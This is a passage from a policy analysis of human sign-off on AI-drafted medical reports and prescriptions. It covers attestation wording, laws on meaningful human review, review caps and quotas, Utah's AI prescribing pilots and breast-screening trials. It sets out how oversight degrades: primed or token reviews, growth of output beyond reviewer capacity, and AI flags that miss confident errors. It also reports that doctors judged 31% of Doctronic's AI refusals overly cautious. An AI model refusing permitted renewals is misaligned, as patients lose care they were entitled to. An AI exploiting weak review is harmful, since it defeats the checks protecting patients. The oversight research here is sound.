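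Rumlow and colleagues used the supervisors' time as a stand-in for the quality of the notes, reasoning that worse notes would need more editing. But if supervisors hardly read the notes, their time would stay the same however bad the notes became. For the same reason, if editing time doesn't rise after AI drafts are introduced, that doesn't by itself show that quality has held up.

Late signatures are better documented. *Evaluation of Documentation Patterns of Trainees and Supervising Physicians Using Data Mining* (Madhavan, Tang and colleagues, 2014) examined the times of 24,443 attestations by supervisors at one urban teaching hospital over seven months. Supervisors completed 73% of them within 24 hours. The other 6,600 came later, and surgeons were slower than other physicians. Treatment doesn't usually wait a day for paperwork, so somebody had probably acted on many of these plans before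 the supervisor approved them, which means the co-signature couldn't have worked as a sign-off.

Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, used logs from 9,775 follow-up visits to an academic eye clinic. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one existing note per visit, and on average under 3% of the notes available. Most of the available notes were probably irrelevant to the visit, and the doctors weren't being asked to co-sign them, but the study suggests that a doctor's access to a record is poor evidence that they read it.

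None of these studies measures how long supervisors read a note before co-signing it, and no published study seems to. Rumlow's figure combines reading, editing, signing and idling. To separate them, researchers would need to record scrolling or eye movements, or ask supervisors questions about notes they had just signed. Without a baseline for how carefully doctors read residents' drafts, nobody can say whether they read AI drafts more or less carefully.

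### What the law counts as human involvement

Medicare's attestation wordings concern payment, while privacy and AI laws address when a human's part in a decision is too small to count.

California has the most usable definition of a human reviewer. Under the state privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology, a reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part covering such decisions.

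A business whose reviewers meet this test falls outside the automated-decision rules, because its technology no longer replaces human decision-making. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their reviewers qualify. An attestation that lists what the reviewer looked at besides the system's output would be one of the few ways to check that claim.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities warn organisations against fabricating human involvement to escape the article. Routinely applying a machine's result without any real influence over it doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all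 the relevant data.

The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank employee's signature may therefore come too late to make the decision a human one.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved Britain's test of meaningful human involvement into statute. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The provisions, in force since 5 February 2026, also let organisations make more kinds of solely automated decision if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. Restrictions remain for sensitive data, including health data. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change without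 a new Act.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, it also prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This second requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum work where the law treats it as disproportionate.

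Two people can verify a match separately without verifying it independently. The Act's preamble suggests that automatically logging each person's verification could be enough. Two officers could therefore each make a primed check, looking at the same suggested match one after the other and clicking "confirm".

These high-risk obligations were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, so anyone relying on Article 14 should confirm the date in the current consolidated text.

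All four laws mainly address the reviewer's ability and power, and none sets a minimum time or requires specific wording. Ability and power rarely change from case to case, so an organisation can record once a year that a signer has the training and authority to reject drafts, and use the attestation only to record what happened in the particular case.

### Who may sign for AI-written code

The Linux kernel's rule that only humans may add "Signed-off-by" follows from what the tag certifies. Contributors who add it agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about their right to submit the code. One of its clauses covers people who pass on someone else's patch unchanged, if that person has already certified it. An AI agent can't certify anything, so a developer who submits an agent's patch can't use this clause and must make the claim about the code's origin themselves.

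Under the kernel's documentation, contributors should also disclose AI help in a separate "Assisted-by" tag that names the agent and model version. The record then identifies the tool that helped and the human responsible for the result, without implying that the tool approved anything. Hospitals could easily do the same on radiology reports. A line naming the drafting system and its version would remove the ambiguity of the lone signature and help the hospital find every affected report if that version later proved faulty.

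### Rewriting a weak attestation

Suppose a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report on a chest CT with this statement:

> I have personally reviewed the images and agree with the documented findings.

It has a pronoun, mentions the images and closely follows the wording that the University of Virginia recommends for residents' readings. It would also fit every scan the radiologist ever signs. A more specific version might read:

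> I opened every series of today's chest CT and the scan from March. I read version 2 of the AI draft. I measured the largest nodule myself. It is 7 mm and in the right upper lobe. I deleted the draft's mention of a left pleural effusion, which I do not see on the images. I did not check the clinical history against the patient's chart.

The times below are rough guesses at what each sentence adds to a review that the radiologist was going to do properly anyway.

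| Sentence | What someone else can check | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every series and the March scan | The image viewer's log, if it covers every server the signer uses | None, if software fills it in from the log |
| Read version 2 of the draft | Whether the signed text came from that version or a later one | None, if software fills it in |
| Measured the nodule: 7 mm | The saved measurement, and a colleague's remeasurement | 20 seconds |
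| Deleted the effusion | A comparison of the draft with the final report, and the images | 10 seconds |
| Did not check the history | Nothing directly, but the next doctor knows not to rely on it | 5 seconds |

The software should fill in the first sentence only when the log supports it. If it inserts the sentence every time, the sentence is not evidence that the signer did what it says. A log with gaps, like the one in the Reddy case, can also make an honest radiologist look like a fraud.

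The second sentence prevents a signature from carrying over to text the signer never saw. The attestation should lapse if the draft changes substantially after signing, as with Linux's "Reviewed-by" tag.

The sentence stating the measurement is the most valuable, but it works only if the draft leaves that field blank until the signer has entered a number, so that the radiologist can't copy the AI's figure. The measurement is then a small independent check in a review otherwise influenced by the AI's draft. It covers only one nodule, however, so a radiologist could measure that nodule carefully and miss a second one. Scans with nothing to measure would need a different task.

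Most reports will have no deletion to describe, and "I changed nothing" is an acceptable entry. The entry is useful when a draft turns out to have been wrong, because it shows whether the signer caught the error, missed it or introduced it.

Without the last sentence, a doctor reading "reviewed" could reasonably assume that the radiologist had checked the history too. Hospitals may dislike putting this gap in the review in writing, but it exists even if the attestation omits it.

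The additions take about 35 seconds per report. For the invented group's 1,000 reports a day, they add nearly ten hours of work, or about $1,460 at the same hourly cost, to the $5,000 it already spends on review. Asking for the measurement on a random fifth of reports, chosen only after the signer has opened the scan, would cut the extra cost to about $790.

None of the studies of co-signed notes compared wordings, so we don't know whether the longer statement would help catch more errors. The argument for it is that an inspector could prove parts of it false. That advantage will fade if signers save one version and paste it into every report, so if time is short, the sentences to keep are the ones that have to change with the patient.

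## Choosing which outputs need a signature and how many one person may sign

At two minutes each, the invented radiology group's 1,000 AI-drafted reports take 33 hours and 20 minutes a day to review. Because of phone calls, breaks and tiredness, hardly anyone can read scans closely for a whole eight-hour shift, so this example assumes each signer manages six hours. Six signers then have 36 hours between them and review about 167 reports each. The longer attestation adds 35 seconds to every report, which raises the total to about 43 hours and requires eight signers.

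With six signers, the group has less than three hours to spare. If one calls in sick, the other five have 30 hours, enough for 900 reports. The group can hold the other 100 until the next day, or the five can cut their time to 108 seconds a report. The faster pace is more tempting, because nobody has to authorise it and no hospital complains about a late report. A rule that requires a signature on everything also needs to cover days when there aren't enough signers.

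### Four ways to choose

The group could require a signature on every report, only on high-risk reports, on every report at first and a sample later, or only on reports that the AI flags as doubtful. To compare these options, suppose 300 of the day's reports are high-risk and contain 15 of the 20 important errors. Also suppose the AI flags 100 reports containing 12 of the errors, and signers still catch 70% of the errors in the reports they review.

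| Rule | Reports read | Signers' time | Cost | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 1,000 | 33.3 hours | $5,000 | 14 | 6 |
| Sign high-risk reports | 300 | 10 hours | $1,500 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Sign a random 5%, after a period of full review | 50 | 1.7 hours | $250 | 0.7 | 19.3 |
| Sign flagged reports | 100 | 3.3 hours | $500 | 8.4 | 11.6 |

Signing everything catches the most errors and doesn't require anyone to know in advance where they are, so it is the obvious choice for a new system. Compared with signing only the flagged reports, it costs another $4,500 a day and catches 5.6 more errors, or about $800 for each additional error. That is worth paying to catch a missed cancer, but not a typo in an appointment reminder. The table probably overstates the benefit of full review, though, because signers who see only flagged reports find something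 wrong in 12 of every 100, rather than 2, and may well stay more alert.

Signing by risk works only if the group can tell which reports are risky before anyone reads them. The type of scan or drug is usually a reasonable guide. If the risk label were useless, the 300 "high-risk" reports would contain only 6 errors, and the signers would catch about 4. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes a strict version for software agents. An organisation widens an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, doesn't count good results in one class as evidence about another, and always requires human approval for some actions.

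A sample protects very few patients directly. Signers who read 5% of the reports catch, on average, fewer than one of the 20 errors made each day. But over 20 working days they read 1,000 reports and find about 14 errors, which is enough to notice if the error rate triples. Sampling measures a system whose error rate the group has already accepted.

Signing only flagged reports is the cheapest way to catch an error, at about $60 each, but nobody reads the other 900 reports. The eight errors among them go unnoticed, and the group could easily conclude that the AI flags all its mistakes. Language models can be wrong without any sign of doubt. Adding a random sample of 50 unflagged reports would cost $250 a day and would find about six of the hidden errors in 20 working days. The group should also control who can change the threshold for a flag, because flagging fewer reports saves money immediately.

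### Output that outgrows its signers

All these calculations assume a constant workload of 1,000 reports a day. Naito argues in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) that the work awaiting approval can outgrow the capacity of the people allowed to approve it. The paper defines supervisory load as the number of outputs multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs. Reviewers can review properly only while the load fits within their available hours. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and the institution adds a fixed number of reviewers each year, the load must eventually exceed the hours reviewers have.

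The load overtakes capacity after *t* years, where

(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*).

Here *g* is the yearly growth of the load, *s* is capacity divided by load at the start, and *a* is the yearly addition to capacity as a share of the original. If the load grows 30% a year and the institution hires nobody after the start, doubling the initial staff delays the point where load exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth works better, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left when staffing is fixed.

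The radiology group starts with very little slack (*s* = 1.08). With one signer added each year, it runs out of hours in about nine months if the load grows 30% a year, and in almost 13 years if the load grows 10% a year.

Naito's argument also depends on who can submit work. It covers fields where anybody can, such as patents, litigation and academic publishing, and expressly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff. Faster drafting doesn't by itself produce more patients to scan, but it can produce more patent applications. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A prescribing app that anyone with a phone can use is probably more like a patent office than a hospital in this respect.

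The assumption that capacity grows linearly is weaker. Each radiology report brings in a fee, so a group with 30% more reports can afford roughly 30% more signers, if it can find them. When capacity grows by the same percentage as the load, the load never catches up. Journals that rely on volunteer reviewers can't expand their capacity this way.

The paper's simulations also assume that the time needed per item grows by 10% to 40% a year, though Naito acknowledges there is no direct evidence for this. Under the main assumptions, hiring and training alone fail after a median of five years. Adding a limit on submissions and a deterrent to complex ones extends this to eight. If the time per item doesn't grow, a limit on submissions is enough for all 30 simulated years. The paper therefore gives good reason to track minutes per report, but it doesn't predict when any particular hospital will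 be overwhelmed.

There is better evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time per item. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

A cap on reviewers' hours keeps them from rushing, but work piles up if more arrives than they can finish. A manager can see that backlog, whereas reports that were read in a hurry look normal. Delays in reading scans can still hurt patients, so a radiology group that reaches its cap should turn down new hospitals instead of letting reports wait.

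### The daily limit on cytology slides

Since the early 1990s, the United States has limited how many slides a cytology screener may examine. Screeners check the slides for abnormal cells, for example in Pap tests for cervical cancer. Congress tightened the law on medical laboratories in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked screeners had missed cancers.

The federal cytology regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, even across several laboratories. The limit is proportionally lower for anyone who screens for less than eight hours, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. Laboratories may not use 100 as a performance target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener based on their accuracy and reassesses it at least every six months.

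The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the Pap tests that each screener calls negative, including some from patients at higher risk, before it reports those results. New York counts these second readings towards the daily limit of whoever does them, according to standards from the Wadsworth Center (2015), the state's public health laboratory. This is sensible to copy, because rules for reviewers often leave the reviewer's own checking out of their workload. A stricter state limit of 80 Pap slides a day appears in draft revisions that the Wadsworth Center published in August 2026.

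Some systems photograph a slide and direct the screener to the most suspicious areas. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that looking only at those areas counts as half a slide, while going on to examine the whole slide because something looks abnormal brings the count to one and a half. A screener who needs the full examination for a fifth of slides could therefore screen about 140 slides a day within the daily limit.

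The same weighting would suit AI drafts, since rewriting a report takes far more work than confirming it. However, finding something suspicious uses three times as much of the day's allowance as finding nothing, so a reviewer whose employer also expects a certain number of slides has a reason not to find it.

Professional groups disagreed about whether the limit was too high or too rigid. ASCT (2012), a society for cytology professionals, told federal advisers that the 100-slide rule predated automated screening and asked for flexibility to use new technology. But in a small 2010 study, Elsheikh and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when screeners examined more than 100 machine-assisted slides a day. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories average no more than 70. The study and the recommendation both support a limit, but no published study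 seems to have measured what the federal rule achieved.

The 10% rescreening rule misses most errors. If a laboratory wrongly calls 50 Pap tests negative, a random tenth contains about five of them, and the second reader will miss some of those. Britain's cervical screening programme instead had staff take a quick second look at every negative slide. A meta-analysis by Arbyn and Schenck (2000) favoured this rapid review over fully re-examining a random 10%. Checking everything briefly can therefore catch more errors than checking a small sample carefully, provided that a brief look is enough to spot them. A brief look may be enough for abnormal cells, but it is less likely to reveal a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph.

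A signer who spends two minutes on each report can review 180 in six hours, so 180 a day would be a natural cap for the radiology group. Reddy's average of 290 a day would have exceeded that cap, but Radiologist A's 43 would not. A cap guards against overload, but not against a signer who has plenty of time and doesn't use it.

### Chart-review quotas

Many US states have required doctors to review a fixed share of the charts kept by the nurse practitioners or physician assistants they supervise. Tennessee's rule for nurse practitioners sets the share at 20% every 30 days. Missouri's sets it at 10% every 14 days, or 20% for charts in which the nurse practitioner prescribed controlled drugs. Mississippi requires 10% or 20 charts a month, whichever is fewer. Georgia's rule is the most clearly based on risk, because the doctor reviews every chart that involves a controlled drug or a bad outcome,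 and 10% of the rest. States revise these rules often, so anyone relying on one should check the current text.

The quotas differ by more than their percentages do. For a nurse practitioner with 400 charts a month, the doctor would review 80 in Tennessee and 20 in Mississippi. If 1% of the charts contain a serious mistake, the chance of reviewing at least one of them is about 55% with 80 charts and about 18% with 20. Under both quotas, the patient has usually gone home with the prescription before the doctor opens the chart, so the review is not a sign-off.

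Evidence on whether the quotas work is indirect. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that when states let nurse practitioners work independently, patients had more routine check-ups and fewer emergency visits for conditions that primary care can manage. This suggests that supervision rules reduce access to care somewhat. But Chan and Chen (2022) found that nurse practitioners in emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs used more resources than doctors and had worse patient outcomes on average. Reviewing doctors might therefore find mistakes to correct, at least in difficult cases. Neither study isolates the effect of chart review. No published study seems to compare a 10% quota with 20%, or with none, and legislators appear to have simply chosen round numbers.

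### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can temporarily suspend some of its rules for an AI company in return for agreed safeguards. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and its review schedule resembles that of Nolla's acne pilot.

| Stage | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it takes effect | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
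| A doctor reviews each prescription afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| A doctor checks a sample | Weekly | 5–10% each month |

Doctronic's figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but other accounts differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) relays a report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in the second stage. For 1,000 patients' renewals, checking 10% means about 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

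New prescriptions from Nolla's AI need fewer approvals than renewals from Doctronic's, but Nolla's AI chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Doctronic's covers 192 drugs, according to Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The list in the draft agreement includes antidepressants and the blood thinner apixaban. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, there would be an average of 1.3 patients per drug, which is almost no evidence about most of the drugs. A separate count for each drug class would provide much better evidence and also fit Jarmak's principle.

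Doctronic's pilot uses all four choices from the radiology example at different points. It excludes controlled drugs and new prescriptions because of their risk. It starts with review of every case and later moves to review of a sample. Throughout, the AI must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate. That figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second doctor saw only renewals the first had questioned, and so could add approvals but not remove any. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors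 called 31% of those refusals overly cautious.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. They were judging information that the AI had collected, so if it never asked about a new symptom, every reviewer could agree and be wrong. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

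The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a similar concern in April, when it called for the state to suspend the pilot and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied by pointing to the safeguards, including automatic referral to a doctor. That doesn't fully answer the board, because a doctor may have noticed that a patient with a routine-looking renewal was overdue for an examination. But the company argues in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so the AI's questions may be more thorough than the usual practice.

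Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects to the staged design itself because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". The criticism is accurate, but continuous review is expensive. According to Bruce, Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, about what the radiology group pays for one two-minute review.

Utah has been cautious so far. After about three months, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but lacked robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months. The state's reviewers may be the next bottleneck, since, according to the slides, the medical board is being asked to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

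### What a clean run proves

Suppose a doctor approves Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be close to 3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing 100 correct prescriptions in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 3 divided by *n* after *n* cases without an error.

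| Cases without an error | Error rate still plausible | Chance of a clean run if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Reviewing a hundred outputs can reveal that a system is wrong one time in ten, but it is very unlikely to catch an error that affects one patient in a thousand, which is roughly how often a dangerous drug interaction might occur. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

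These limits also depend on the doctor noticing every error. If doctors catch 70%, as in the radiology group, 100 apparently clean cases are compatible with a true error rate of a little over 4%, and 500 with almost 0.9%. The early patients must also resemble the later ones, but an app's first customers may be younger or healthier than the people who join once it is well known.

The software must stay the same too. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors judged some refusals too cautious. That may be an improvement, but the first 250 patients would then have tested a different system from the one that later works unsupervised. A substantial change should restart the count, or at least the count for the kinds of case it affects.

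The review schedule in Doctronic's draft agreement sets a patient count for ending the stage, but no pass mark for the measures it lists, such as the rate of agreement with doctors. A better rule would state the highest error rate the organisation will accept, the number of reviews needed to test it, and what would return the system to full review. For a maximum error rate of 1%, the test requires 300 cases without an error, or more cases if reviewers find any errors.

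### Letting AI decide how many people read a scan

The strongest evidence for rationing human review comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

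The AI group needed 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692). Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and false alarms were about equally common. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, counted interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next appointment. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the double-reading group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse.

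MASAI doesn't fully isolate the effect of choosing which scans get a second reader, because the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and, on the more suspicious scans, its marks. That help probably led them to find some of the extra cancers. Every scan still had at least one human reader, so the trial supports dropping many second readings but didn't test removing the only human reader.

ScreenTrustCAD, at a Stockholm hospital, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. Two radiologists and the AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and Dembrower and colleagues (2023) compared combinations of their answers. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, and the two radiologists found 250. The AI alone found 246, which also met the study's standard for being no worse than the two radiologists. That result still depended on radiologists, who discussed every scan that any reader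 had flagged and decided whether to recall the woman. The published comparison counts cancers found at screening, so unlike MASAI's final results, it doesn't show how many appeared later.

Another AI system did worse. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), either AI or a radiologist read the scans first, and then a second radiologist read them with the first reader's marks visible. The researchers set the AI to find about as many cancers as the human first readers, but it raised far more false alarms. With AI first, the final decisions caught 85% of cancers, compared with 91% when a radiologist went first. They would also have recalled an estimated 208 women per 1,000 instead of 168. The study included only 220 women's scans, and both recall rates are many times higher than MASAI's 2%, so the readers weren't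 behaving as they would in a real programme. Still, a hospital can't assume the Swedish results carry over to whatever software it buys.

The radiology group could borrow MASAI's design by having one signer read every report and a second signer read the riskiest tenth. Those 1,100 readings a day would take 36 hours and 40 minutes, which is 40 minutes more than its six signers have.

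## Keeping the second look independent of the first

Giving the riskiest tenth of the group's reports a second signer takes 200 extra minutes and costs $500 a day. Suppose those 100 reports contain 10 of the day's 20 errors, and the first signer catches seven. An equally careful second signer whom the first hasn't influenced should catch about two of the other three, at roughly $240 each. A second signer who goes along with the first catches none, for the same $500.

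### When two checks multiply

If each of two readers misses 20% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, they both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. The second reader has then removed four-fifths of the errors that would have got through. If the second reader always follows the first, the pair misses the same 20% as one reader alone. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

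If two readers each miss 20% of errors, both will miss the same error 4% of the time only if the second reader still misses just 20% of the errors that the first reader missed.

Two readers can miss the same errors even when neither influences the other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 80 of 100 errors are plain and 20 are subtle, and any reader misses 5% of the plain ones and 80% of the subtle ones. Each reader misses 20 on average. Two readers who never communicate will both miss about 13, almost all of them subtle, instead of the 4 expected if their misses were statistically independent.

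Different training or a different method can help when both checkers find the same cases difficult. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives the example of a pharmacist who recalculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe, followed by a nurse who recalculates the dose from the order. They are unlikely to make the same arithmetic mistake, but if the order contains the wrong body weight, both will calculate the same wrong dose.

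### When the second reader can see the first answer

The largest comparison comes from breast screening in England. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the mammograms of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The data came from CO-OPS, a trial about reader fatigue and the order in which people read images. Each reader decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and arbitration settled disagreements. The screening software had a blind setting that replaced the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". Second readers worked blind for 34% of the women.

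| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls when the first did (woman's first screening) | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls when the first did not (woman's first screening) | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer (predictive value) | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |

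Seeing that the first reader had recalled a patient made second readers about five percentage points more likely to do the same, while seeing an all-clear made no difference. That may be because most mammograms are normal, so second readers already expected an all-clear.

The copied recalls matter because cases usually skip arbitration when both readers agree. A second reader who repeats the first reader's false alarm therefore removes the third check as well as the second. With blinding, about 200 fewer women per 100,000 had to come back for tests, and a larger share of those who did had cancer.

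Blinding had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. When Cooper and colleagues included interval cancers from the next three years, screening had caught 82.4% of all cancers with blinding and 82.6% without it.

Nobody had randomly assigned the blind setting, and most centres used one setting almost all the time. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), and copying can't explain this because first readers decide first. The centres that blinded may therefore have had more experienced staff or different patients. The six centres that used both settings showed similar results, which is weak evidence against this explanation. General differences between centres are less likely to explain the copying, because they should also have affected the results for women whom the first reader passed.

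An AI draft gives the signer much more than a one-word verdict, so its influence could be larger. (The next section covers experiments with wrong AI suggestions.)

### What a blinded second reader adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the other's opinion, and the programme recalled every woman either flagged. The first readers found 616 cancers, or 6.2 per 1,000 screenings. The second readers found another 82, which raised the rate to 7.0.

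To find those 82 cancers, the programme recalled another 612 women, 530 of whom did not have cancer. That is about seven and a half recalls per additional cancer, compared with fewer than five for the first readers. Finding each additional cancer took about 1,200 second readings.

The extra cancers may have been less dangerous on average. Of the invasive ones that only the second reader found, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some might never have caused harm, though finding others early may have spared women harsher treatment. The study also had no unblinded group, so it measures the value of a second reader but can't show whether blinding helped.

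The figures show how independent the blinded readers' misses were. Another 162 cancers appeared in the two years after screening, and the programme found six more because the staff who took the images had flagged scans that both radiologists passed. Including these, there were 866 cancers, of which the first readers missed 250, or 29%. If the second readers were equally good and their misses were unrelated to the first readers', the two would have jointly missed about 72 cancers, but they jointly missed 168. Some of the cancers that appeared later were probably invisible at screening, so any reader would have missed them.

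An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, compared blinded with unblinded reading. Blinded pairs caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded pairs, but raised more false alarms. Readers seemed to find more cancers when blinded in the Netherlands, but not in England. One likely reason is that the Dutch programme acted on every disagreement, while the English centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

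### The cost of settling disagreements

In the original CO-OPS trial, 13 centres sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 sent them to a group. Both methods of arbitration take more time from people who are usually senior and busy.

Arbitration by a third reader can be worth the time because it is limited to doubtful cases, those on which the first two readers disagreed. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports 5,635 arbitrations over two rounds of screening at a service covering Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire. The third readers recalled 27% of the women, and 128 had cancer, or one for every 44 arbitrations. These were only 3.6% of the service's cancers.

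The share was much higher in Norway. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, 697 of the 3,024 cancers found in 487,118 screenings, or 23%, came from cases where the readers had disagreed. The gap may reflect differences in how readers in the two countries score doubtful images.

A less visible drawback is that arbitration can overrule the reader who was right. For 117 of the 911 Norwegian women with interval cancers, a reader's concern had been dismissed in a consensus discussion. Some of those cancers may have been new, or in a different place from what the reader had noticed. Both readers had passed another 735 of the women, so there was no disagreement to arbitrate.

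The Dutch researchers also had a third reader review the disagreements to estimate what arbitration would have done in their programme. With blinded readers, it would have cut recalls from 3.3% of women to 2.2%, but the share of cancers caught would have fallen from 83% to 76%. With unblinded readers, that share would have fallen from about 76% to 73%. Arbitration would have removed more than half of blinding's advantage in catching cancers, which fits the English results.

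Readers can also settle disagreements by discussion without letting one overrule the other's concern. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 older, film-based screenings in the Netherlands. When two radiologists disagreed, they discussed the case and referred the woman for tests if either still thought it necessary. Referring every disagreement without discussion would have sent 25 more women for tests and found only two more cancers. However, the second readers could see the first opinion if they looked, so fully blinded readers might have had more to discuss.

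The choice of second reader also mattered. Two of the eight radiologists in that study were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

### Nurses who check together

In many hospitals, the second check on a medicine is independent in policy but not in practice. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes her team's study, in which observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to patients at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses independently. The policy barred nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check, and included a flow chart of each nurse's role.

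Nurses fully double-checked over 93% of these doses, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse primed the other by saying something about what to expect. An auditor who counted signatures would have concluded that the policy was working well.

A reviewer who didn't know which doses had a second check compared what the nurses gave with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the rest. Many of the errors were minor, because the count includes any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Primed checks had no measurable benefit over single checks, but only 231 doses went without a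 complete double-check, so a modest benefit is possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether they work.

The results were better where nurses could choose. Policy didn't require a second check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one on 416 of them. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the doses that one nurse checked alone. Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so a primed check isn't necessarily useless. A nurse who asks for help with a particular doubt gives the colleague something specific to look for, while a nurse who asks because policy requires it may only want a signature. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. Nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, which may explain some of the difference in errors.

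The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time the first nurse spent finding a second nurse. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours a day, or A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook's article gives higher figures, about 300 hours a day and $4.5 million a year, for a hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses a day.

### Testing checks that really are independent

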